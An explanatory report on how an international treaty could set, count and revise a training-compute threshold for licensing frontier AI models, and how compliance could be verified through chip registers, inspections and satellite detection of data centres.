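# Setting and revising the licensing threshold in an international treaty on frontier AI

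## What a licensing trigger does and why its level is hard to fix

In a licensing treaty for frontier AI, states would agree that developers in their territory may not train, or may not release, the most powerful AI models without official approval. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer might need a licence before starting a training run, or only before giving the public access to the model. Either way, the treaty needs a test, called the trigger, to separate the few projects that need approval from the many that do not. Most proposed triggers are based on a number, the threshold, which states would have to agree on, check and eventually change.

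No international treaty sets a licensing threshold for frontier AI. The thresholds in force are domestic ones or the European Union's. Every regime compared in *Beyond Training* (2026) bases its threshold on training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to produce a model. President Biden set the earliest of these thresholds for US developers in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025. At the international level there are only proposals. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a full treaty text for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human ability. They concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

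The argument for licensing by treaty is that a national rule applies only within one country. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, collect the usual reasons: the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so checking compliance takes cooperation; harm from a model does not stay in the country that built it; and competing states are tempted to neglect safety.

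### Training, FLOP and capability

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer sets their values by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring the error in its predictions, and adjusting the parameters to reduce that error. This is all arithmetic, mostly addition and multiplication, and a single step on numbers with a decimal point is called a floating-point operation. FLOP is the total number of these operations, and FLOP/s is the number per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

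*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one NVIDIA A100, a processor used for AI, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, and at that rate would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Frontier models need vastly more, so developers link thousands of specialised AI chips in data centres that draw large amounts of power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists this physical footprint among the main attractions of regulating compute. Leaked figures in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At peak speed, those chips would have performed roughly 6 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, about a third of that, because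 chips in a large cluster do not run at peak speed for months.

Pre-training is the long first training run on a broad mass of data. In post-training, developers train the model further on narrower material or reward it for good answers. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning, one form of post-training, usually took around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, but that improvements made after pre-training could add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. The treaty's counting rules determine whether post-training counts towards the threshold.

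Regulators might base a licensing trigger on training compute because more of it, together with more data and more parameters, has so far produced more capable models. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring more ability at real tasks, though less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites the development of GPT-3, where early models scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. (Some researchers think that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring.) More ability tends to mean more potential for harm, but that also depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler describe this as a chain from compute to error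 to capability to risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

A developer can calculate the compute of a training run before starting it, from the design of the model and the quantity of data. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. A treaty that requires approval before certain runs start therefore needs a trigger that can be known in advance, even if it is crude.

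Three thresholds recur in laws and proposals. Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much training compute, so the threshold in the table's last row is a thousand times the one in the first.

| Threshold | A model above it | Its estimated training compute | Use in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | AlphaGo Master (2017), which plays the board game Go | more than 10^23 FLOP | US order of 2023, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (revoked) |
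| 10^25 FLOP | GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act |
| 10^26 FLOP | Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | US order of 2023, for models in general (revoked) |

In Epoch AI's data, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and xAI's Grok-3 was the first above 10^26. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27 FLOP, more than fifty million times the total for GPT-1 in 2018. These figures are mostly outside estimates, because the large developers do not publish details of their training.

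### Reporting, licensing and prohibition

A threshold has no effect until a duty begins there, and the duty can be of three very different weights.

Under a reporting threshold, a developer must tell an authority about a training run and may then proceed. The US order required companies training models above 10^26 FLOP to disclose their plans, the measures that protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests, but it gave the government no power to refuse the project. The EU rule at 10^25 FLOP goes further by requiring developers to assess and reduce risk, but it does not make them wait for permission before training either.

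A developer whose model reaches a licensing threshold must wait for the authority's decision. The authority can refuse, or approve with conditions on security, testing or release. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, one domestic proposal, the draft US Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would require registration and benchmark tests from developers of lower-compute models, and a safety plan and a permit from developers of higher-compute models.

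A prohibition threshold leaves nothing to apply for. Above it, nobody trains.

One treaty can use several of these at once. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, developers need no approval below 10^22 FLOP, need approval and accept monitoring from 10^22 to 10^24, and may not train models above 10^24. Scholefield and colleagues found several proposals with a band in which only a joint international laboratory may build models, sometimes with an outright ban above that band.

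Two thresholds can therefore be compared only together with the duties they trigger. Heim and Koessler hold that, other things equal, a stricter requirement should have a higher threshold, so that the heaviest duties fall on the fewest models. But Scher and colleagues place their ban at a tenth of the level at which the EU requires only notification and risk management, because they want to stop the growth of AI capability altogether, and a ban set above the existing frontier would let it continue for a while.

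### The four decisions

Even if the negotiating states agree on which risk worries them and which duty they want to impose, they still have four things to settle.

1. What to measure. Training compute is the common choice. The alternatives are the money a developer spends, the capabilities a model shows in tests, or some combination.
2. Where to put the number. Heim and Koessler distinguish thresholds above the frontier (only models larger than any so far), at the frontier, and below it, where the margin of safety is widest and the number of harmless models in scope is largest.
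3. How the number changes. An absolute threshold stays put until someone acts. A relative threshold moves by itself, for instance by always standing at one tenth of the largest training run to date.
4. Who changes it. In the US order this was the Secretary of Commerce, and in the EU it is the European Commission. A treaty has no such ready-made authority. Its members could keep the power for themselves, hand it to a technical body of experts, or leave it to a few powerful states.

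The threshold's initial level, its form and the procedure for revising it constrain each other. A rough first guess is enough if a technical body can change the number within weeks, because mistakes are easy to correct. But if every change needs the consent of every member, the first guess may have to last for years, which gives governments reason to fight over it. Someone must still establish the size of the largest run under a relative threshold, even though it seems to remove the problem of who decides, and developers have commercial reasons to keep that information secret.

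### Two ways to be wrong

Any threshold will catch some models that turn out to be harmless and miss some that turn out to be dangerous. With a single measure, lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones, and raising it does the opposite. To reduce both kinds of error at once, negotiators have to improve the measure or add a second test after the first.

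The burden of covering a harmless model depends on the duty the threshold triggers. Reporting requires paperwork. Licensing brings delay, the cost of safety tests, and work for officials who could have been examining something else. Prohibition means losing the model and any benefits it might have had. The number of models covered rises quickly as the threshold drops below the frontier. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted 127 models known to exceed 10^23 FLOP by 2024, and 94 more that probably did.

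The opposite error, missing a dangerous model, is harder to see because no authority has examined the model. Some dangerous models are small. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a drug-design tool built to avoid toxic molecules. When researchers reversed its goal, it generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in less than six hours, including some known biochemical agents. No threshold meant for frontier models would cover such a system, so a treaty on frontier AI has to leave it to other law. Other models fall below the threshold even though they are the kind the treaty is meant to cover. A developer can use less compute for training and more for each answer, by having the model reason at length or try many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example in which this reduces the training needed for a capability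 from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP. The hundredfold reduction is not a measured result, but it is undisputed that using more compute per answer can reduce the training a capability requires.

People who agree on all of this still disagree about the level, because they weigh the errors differently. Scher and colleagues argue that the threshold should be low, because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities and the harm from setting it too high could be enormous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that a threshold covering general-purpose models below the frontier is unwarranted for now, because those models have not posed extreme risks so far. That record is real evidence about the models it covers, but much weaker evidence about the models a developer could make at the same scale with next year's methods, which a treaty would also have to govern.

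Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as an "initial filter" that picks out models for a closer look, with tests of the model itself deciding what happens next. This fits licensing well, because the application is a chance to examine the model, and a model that proves harmless can go ahead. It doesn't help with a prohibition, because no model would reach the testing stage.

### Why a good number goes bad

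Even if negotiators set the threshold at exactly the right level on the day of signature, several developments will then start to make it wrong, some making it too high and others too low.

The most familiar difficulty is algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach a given capability with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls it the most widely discussed structural threat to this approach. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better methods for language models had the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that pace, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP when the treaty was signed would take about 6 × 10^24 three years later, and a threshold still at 10^26 would not cover it. This is an argument for lowering the threshold over time.

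Growth in hardware and spending doesn't change what a 10^26 FLOP model can do, but it lets many more developers train one. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the world's total capacity in AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If trends hold, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will rise from one in early 2025 to more than 200 by 2030. It concludes that regulators will have to handle many more models or raise the threshold.

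The revoked US order shows how quickly the frontier can overtake a fixed threshold. Its drafters chose 10^26 FLOP to capture future models, and as late as July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model of that size. Grok-3 passed the threshold in February 2025. By 2026, less than three years after the order was issued, the largest training runs used nearly ten times that much compute.

The case for licensing models of a certain size also weakens if years of testing show that they do little harm, or if defences against misuse improve, and the threshold should then rise. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall, and say it is not obvious which way it should move. Improved methods are a reason to lower the threshold, because they make models below it more dangerous, but also a reason to raise it,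 because they bring startups and universities over it. A national regulator can decide which reason should count for more, but states in a treaty would first have to agree on this, and those with the largest AI industries have different stakes in the answer from those trying to catch up.

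## How training compute is counted

Developers can estimate the training compute of a model from its design or from the chips that trained it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU AI Act, allow either method. The estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement.

### Counting from the model

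Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer runs each token through the model (the forward pass), then works backwards to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the cost is about two operations per parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts the backward pass at twice that. The total is six operations per parameter for every token:

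C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, with repeats included.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold.

This shortcut works for dense transformers. The transformer is the standard design for language models, and a dense one uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, and P counts only those. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion on any one token, P is 40 billion. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates tokens in a passage to one another, which grows with the length of the passage. This omission matters little for Llama. *Training Compute Thresholds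 - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, reports that a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method needs no knowledge of the model:

C = N × H × U × L

N is the number of chips, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, U is utilisation (the share of that peak the chips reach), and L is the length of the run in seconds.

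Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. In language-model training, chips typically achieve between 20% and 60% of their peak, a share called utilisation, because they spend time waiting for data or earlier steps. If utilisation was 40%, the cluster performed about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s and would have needed 68 days to reach 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector who assumed 50% for the same 68 days would estimate 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

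For 23 models with enough published detail to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Some of the difference comes from guesswork about utilisation, and some from the methods measuring slightly different things. Chips sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later, and only the hardware log counts this repeated work. However, the log misses anything that ran on another company's chips. Using the wrong peak speed also causes errors, since a chip's peak at 8-bit precision is about double its peak at 16-bit.

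Near a threshold, a factor of 1.4 can determine whether a run is covered. A run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP by one method could be 1.1 × 10^25 by the other, which is above the EU threshold of 10^25. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 9.5 × 10^24. A treaty would need a rule like this, because otherwise two governments could disagree in good faith about whether a run needs a licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that existing regimes rely on self-reported figures, so governments would also need a way to check the inputs.

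### Which operations belong to the model

Choices about what to include cause much larger differences. The Commission asks developers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributed to the finished model's capabilities. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues instead applies its limits to each training run separately, and defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters.

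| Compute in question | European Commission | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at different precisions | Every operation counts as one | 16-bit equivalent or actual number, whichever is higher |
| Failed and experimental runs | Excluded if only the lessons carry over | Each run faces the limits by itself |
| Generating synthetic data | Included, unless the data are publicly accessible | No specific rule |
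| Training a larger model used as teacher | Excluded | No specific rule |
| Reinforcement learning | Included, except the training of separate scoring models | Included in the definition of a training run |
| Merged models | Includes the training of all the merged parameters | No specific rule |
| Later training by another firm | New duties above one third of the original compute | At most 10^23 FLOP in each post-training run |

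Precision is the least troublesome of these. Halving the bits per number typically doubles a chip's speed, so developers prefer low precision, and Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit operations does only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. Counting every operation equally, whatever its precision, therefore seems reasonable. If a treaty counted only 16-bit equivalents, a run in 8-bit arithmetic would count as half its size. The draft's "whichever is higher" clause prevents that by counting 10^24 8-bit operations as 10^24. The clause is stricter than the Commission's rule only for high precision, where 6 × 10^23 32-bit operations would count as 1.2 × 10^24 and exceed the draft's ban.

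Whether to count failed runs is more contentious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agrees with the Commission in its *Issue Brief* that developers should leave out discarded versions, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Critics reply that this leaves a substantial part of development without oversight. If developers need a licence before training starts, it is more practical to apply the threshold to each run than to the final model, because nobody yet knows which runs will fail. Under the draft treaty, a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP needs approval even if the developer later deletes the result. A large search for good training settings also counts as a training run if it updates parameters.

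### Synthetic data and teachers

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. They may also train a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model, which is called distillation. In both cases, the compute total depends heavily on the counting rule, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a firm has Llama 3.1 405B write one trillion tokens and trains a new model with 20 billion parameters on them. Writing takes only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so it costs about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the small model costs 1.2 × 10^23. There are then three possible totals:

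- 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP if only the small model's own training counts. This is the natural reading of the draft treaty, and also the Commission's answer if the text is publicly accessible.
- 9.3 × 10^23 if the writing counts too, which is the Commission's answer if the text is private.
- 3.9 × 10^25 if the count also includes the training of the teacher.

The largest figure is more than 300 times the smallest, and it is the only one above the EU threshold.

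The Commission's rule also counts the compute used to generate discarded text. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count, since the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Industry has argued against tracking the compute used to generate synthetic data at all, partly because an entire synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training data. Erben and colleagues would also leave out reusable synthetic data, which they compare to text written by people because it can help train any number of models and an auditor would struggle to tell which model wrote it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

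One teacher model can serve thousands of students, and nobody knows how to divide its training compute among them, which is the argument for leaving that compute out. But a student can acquire abilities that would have taken far more compute to develop from scratch, and the count is then a poor measure of what the student can do. A treaty could fix this by counting all the compute in a model's ancestry back to a set date, including the training of any model that supplied data. Governments would need records of the whole lineage. They would also need to exempt ordinary web text, because large models have written some of it and counting their training would put very small models over the threshold.

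Two other rules in the draft treaty partly make up for what a FLOP count misses. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on an approved list, and this restriction covers data generation. Inspectors also get access to the training data. Officials could therefore refuse a distillation run even if its FLOP count looked modest.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. The attempts can take far more compute than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both the search and the learning, because the moves were valuable mainly for training that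 particular version of the program. The Commission's general rule leads to the same result. Scher and colleagues include reinforcement learning and repeated self-play in their definition of a training run, but they do not say whether the attempts count. A final treaty text should specify this.

How to count fine-tuning compute was a minor question for language models when fine-tuning took only around 1% as much compute as pre-training. But DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, mostly to improve reasoning. Erben and colleagues say they would probably not have anticipated such a shift a year earlier.

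Even a complete count of training compute can be a poor measure of what post-training achieved. When the research institute AllenAI trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers, the main calculations took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute already used to train the model. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is small, but it took very little compute, and a similar technique aimed at one dangerous skill would barely add to the total. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track techniques in detail if these together use less than 20% of the compute, unless the regulator asks. The exception is important because the amount of compute a technique uses is a weak guide to its effect.

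### Merged and modified models

Developers can combine the parameters of several trained models into one model with very little further compute. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP, the Commission's rule implies a total of 10^26. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10^25, because combining models adds much less capability than the summed compute suggests. They concede that this could conceal compute. For models that share a common base, they would count the base once and add the separate training of each branch, so that all the compute is counted exactly once. Under the draft treaty, the limit applies to each of the ten runs separately, and it is unclear whether merging the models counts as a training run. Adopting the common-base rule would close this gap in the treaty.

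Similar problems arise when several firms train a model in turn. The Commission adds all later training by the original developer to the same model's total. Another firm takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold. The Commission admits that few modifications may reach this level at present. It also looks at each modification separately. If three firms in succession each added a fifth of the original compute, the model would have had 60% more training, but none of the firms would have taken on a developer's duties. A running total for the model, to which each firm adds its own compute, would solve this.

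Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training because developers have already released the parameters of many models trained with more compute than the draft allows. Governments can't realistically stop people from using those models, but they can try to prevent large modifications. The draft does not add successive runs together, but every run above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, so officials could notice a series of runs and refuse the next one.

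### Compute spent on answers

Inference means running a finished model to produce answers. It leaves the parameters unchanged, so neither the EU nor the draft treaty counts it as training, even though it can substitute for some training.

The compute used for a single answer is too small to affect whether a model crosses a training threshold, even when the model reasons at length. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8.1 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it generates, so a 500-token answer takes about 4 × 10^14 FLOP, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes a hundred times as much. More than 900 million of the longer answers would be needed to equal the compute used to train the model. Adding inference to the training total would not help, because the sum would mostly reflect how many customers the model had.

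The amount of training compute that a given amount of inference compute can replace probably varies a great deal between tasks. It should be largest where a system can check its own attempts, as in much of mathematics and programming, and smaller where the system cannot recognise the best answer. If so, no single conversion factor would work for all models.

Compute used to generate answers is inference if the developer sells them, but if it generates the same answers privately to train its next model, the Commission counts the compute towards that model.

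Negotiators could account for inference compute by setting a lower training threshold. If they accepted the hypothetical hundredfold saving in training compute in *Beyond Training*, they would have to set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP to cover the capabilities of a 10^26 FLOP model. It would then cover every model between those two levels, including the many that nobody will ever run with enough inference compute to reach those capabilities.

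## Why compute can be checked across borders, and how low a threshold can go

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP would require licenses for harmless models. It would also make cheating easier to hide, because a smaller run needs fewer chips, less electricity and fewer people. Governments in a licensing treaty would want evidence that their rivals are obeying it, so the lowest workable threshold depends partly on what they can detect in each other's territory. Limits on nuclear tests similarly depended on what seismographs could detect.

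### What makes compute checkable

AI chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and take up almost no space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* bases its case for compute on this difference. Frontier training requires large numbers of chips, and governments can restrict who gets them and inspectors can count them. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so a control system would need the cooperation of relatively few firms. Electricity is physical too, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that accounting for all of it would be more intrusive than accounting for chips, because it has so many other uses.

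Compute can also be checked before a run begins, because the developer can estimate it in advance and can't start without the chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which the developer notifies its government or an international body of a planned run, and the company that owns the data centre verifies the notification before granting access. A licence could work the same way.

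Tests of a finished model come later and are harder for an outsider to rely on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that inspectors would have to know they were testing the right model, and that both sides would want to protect their secrets. The inspectors would also depend on a science of testing that is still at an early stage. A count of operations doesn't depend on that science, though it is a crude proxy for risk.

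### Checking what a developer declares

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors must establish that a declared run took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres ran no other large workloads, and that no unknown data centres exist. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit whichever task the inspectors perform worst, so doing the other three well adds little.

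Inspectors can check a developer's description of a training run by repeating parts of the run. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the training data and code. Inspectors choose a few intervals at random, rerun them on computers they trust, and check whether the results roughly match the saved copies. If they match, inspectors can have some confidence in the record and use it to calculate the run's total FLOP. Researchers still need better tests for fabricated records.

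Opening those files to foreign inspectors would expose a company's most valuable secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) describes a way to avoid this. During the run, the developer's hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which reveal nothing about the data but would show if anyone later replaced it. The developer then takes the data to a neutral data centre that both governments oversee. Agreed code runs the checks there, and only the verdict leaves the data centre.

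Inspectors need a different method, compute accounting, to find undeclared work. They estimate the total arithmetic a data centre performed, for instance from the power its chips drew, and subtract the declared work. Any remainder could be an undeclared run.

In a large data centre, even a small error in this estimate is a lot of compute. At 50% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year. An error of 1% is then 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for one run above the EU threshold or sixteen runs of 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues think external sensors are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. A treaty with a threshold of 10^24 FLOP could not allow that at a site this big, so inspectors would need a more exact method, such as secure counters inside the chips.

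### Looking for what nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, ask which checks stop working as the threshold falls. They start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and they split the job into three sub-problems:

- preventing violations with chips that inspectors already monitor;
- making sure that newly manufactured chips enter monitored facilities;
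- finding existing chips that their owners have hidden.

For monitored chips, Koopmanschap and Barten assume a very strict regime. Every AI chip sits in a facility with inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic, and the authorities cut the power if doubts remain. Because the regime covers each chip individually, they expect it to keep working as the threshold falls, though at a higher cost. Complete shutdown is a convincing last resort for a treaty that bans large runs. It suits licensing less well, because licensed work is supposed to continue, and inspectors would again have to estimate what the running chips are doing.

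Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking new chips through their narrow supply chain. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the specialised packaging AI chips need. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory these chips use, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and governments could halt production wherever tracking proved impossible. Very low thresholds might eventually make secret chip factories practical, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such factories to remain easier to find than the hidden data centres that would matter at the same threshold.

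Koopmanschap and Barten expect enforcement to fail first on existing chips that are hidden. Using public information, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns the chips isn't enough to locate them, and the large data centres that Epoch AI has located hold only about 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder and leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

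Satellites can fill part of the gap. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW of power and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings. The main evidence comes from an automated classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample. It missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW.

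There are also many more small sites to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, against 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, roughly the power 100 H100s need. Millions of ordinary commercial customers have a similar demand for electricity.

They conclude that facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

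The 10,000 figure is uncertain because, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, it rests on a single open analysis. That analysis shows that outsiders can find sites of that size, but it doesn't establish how much smaller a site they could find. Intelligence agencies may do better with unpublished methods. The range for concealed facilities is even more uncertain. Negotiators could use 10,000 as a working figure, but they would want to ask their own agencies before basing a treaty on it.

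### The detection limit in FLOP

Treaty thresholds count operations, whereas satellites find buildings. To get from one to the other, one has to assume how fast the chips work and how long they run. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 4.9 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Dividing the size of a run by this speed gives its duration. For 10^25 FLOP:

10^25 ÷ (4.9 × 10^18) ≈ 2.0 × 10^6 seconds, or about 23 days

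The same calculation for other facilities and thresholds gives these times:

| Facility | Approximate power | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | 234 days | 6.4 years | 64 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | 23 days | 234 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | 2.3 days | 23 days | 234 days |
| 100,000 H100s | 100 MW | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |

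If a secret run is only worth doing when it finishes within about eight months, a violator needs roughly 10,000 H100s for 10^26 FLOP, 1,000 for 10^25 and 100 for 10^24. Only the 10^26 run requires a site that outsiders would probably notice, and even that assumes the violator doesn't try to hide it. The site could be a tenth of the smallest size likely to be detected at 10^25, and a hundredth at 10^24.

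A search for buildings could therefore give some help in checking compliance with a threshold of 10^26, but very little with the EU's 10^25 and almost none with the ban at 10^24 in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the pessimistic end of the concealment range is right, even 10^26 is too low, because a hidden facility with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10^26 run in 23 days and a 10^27 run, about the size of the largest known, in 234 days.

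These times will shorten. The satellite limit is a limit on power and cooling, so as chips do more arithmetic per watt, more compute fits into a site below 10 MW. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, at double the peak speed, would already cut the 234 days to 117. Developers are also learning to train one model across several sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, although it is unclear whether this approach can keep up with the frontier. Meanwhile, algorithmic progress reduces the compute that a dangerous capability requires, so the treaty would need a lower threshold to cover the danger even as the lowest threshold that satellites can support rises.

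A threshold below the detection limit would still have some effect, because the limit matters mainly when a government hides a project or helps a company hide one. In a country that enforces the treaty, a company that rents its chips leaves billing records, and national inspectors can inspect a company that builds its own data centre. Negotiators could require licences above a low threshold, with each government enforcing the rule at home, and promise mutual verification only above a higher one. For projects between the two thresholds, rival governments would largely have to trust each other to enforce the rule.

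### Following chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would put most of the effort into tracking chips and rely less on finding secret data centres. Governments would first declare the chips on their territory. Inspectors would visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. From then on, every new chip would go on a register at the factory. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check the location and owner of randomly sampled chips until the chips are destroyed. If the register is complete, a chip in a small room is as easy to account for as one in a large hall.

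A chip register would have to be nearly complete to rule out secret runs. If the world's 20.2 million chips performed like H100s on average, the register could miss only about 10,000 of them, or one in 2,000, to exclude a secret run of 10^26 FLOP within eight months. It would have to account for the other 99.95%. To exclude a run of 10^24 FLOP, it could miss only 100 chips, or one in 200,000. These figures assume the worst case, in which one violator holds all the missing chips. Still, with perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, governments would begin far from either standard.

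The unregistered stock would stop growing once every new chip was registered. If world computing capacity kept growing about 3.3-fold a year, unregistered chips that made up 5% of it at signature would make up less than 0.5% two years later. But until they wore out, they could perform as many operations as before. They could still be used to evade an absolute threshold of 10^24 or 10^25 operations, and the risk would grow if members later lowered the threshold. A relative threshold that rose with the frontier would eventually exceed what those chips could train, but it would then no longer cover models of that size.

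A low threshold also requires a register with very few exemptions. Koopmanschap and Barten record that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues applies monitoring from a capacity of 16 H100s. At 50% utilisation, a group of chips that size would take four years to perform 10^24 FLOP. Monitoring such small groups is useful if someone might combine several of them, but it brings university laboratories and small firms into a system designed for frontier developers.

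Remote checks could spare inspectors some visits. A server in a known place sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick enough reply shows that the chip is nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of less than $1 million over several years to set up and run a network of several dozen servers, and rates the software version as achievable in the near term. The method can confirm the location of registered chips but can't find unregistered ones.

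### What exists and what is still research

Today's verification methods are mostly inspections, records and human sources. The more exact technical methods, which are most needed for low thresholds, are still in development.

| Task | Usable today | Needs more development |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm a declared run | Site inspections, cloud providers' records | Repeat runs that resist fabricated records, neutral data centres, secure FLOP counters in chips |
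| Find undeclared work at a known site | Rough power monitoring, software that recognises AI training where the operator cooperates | Precise compute accounting, secure taps on the links between chips |
| Track new chips | Export controls, analysis of trade data | An international register, remote location checks |
| Find hidden chips | Satellites for large sites, whistleblowers, national intelligence | Reliable ways to find small sites |

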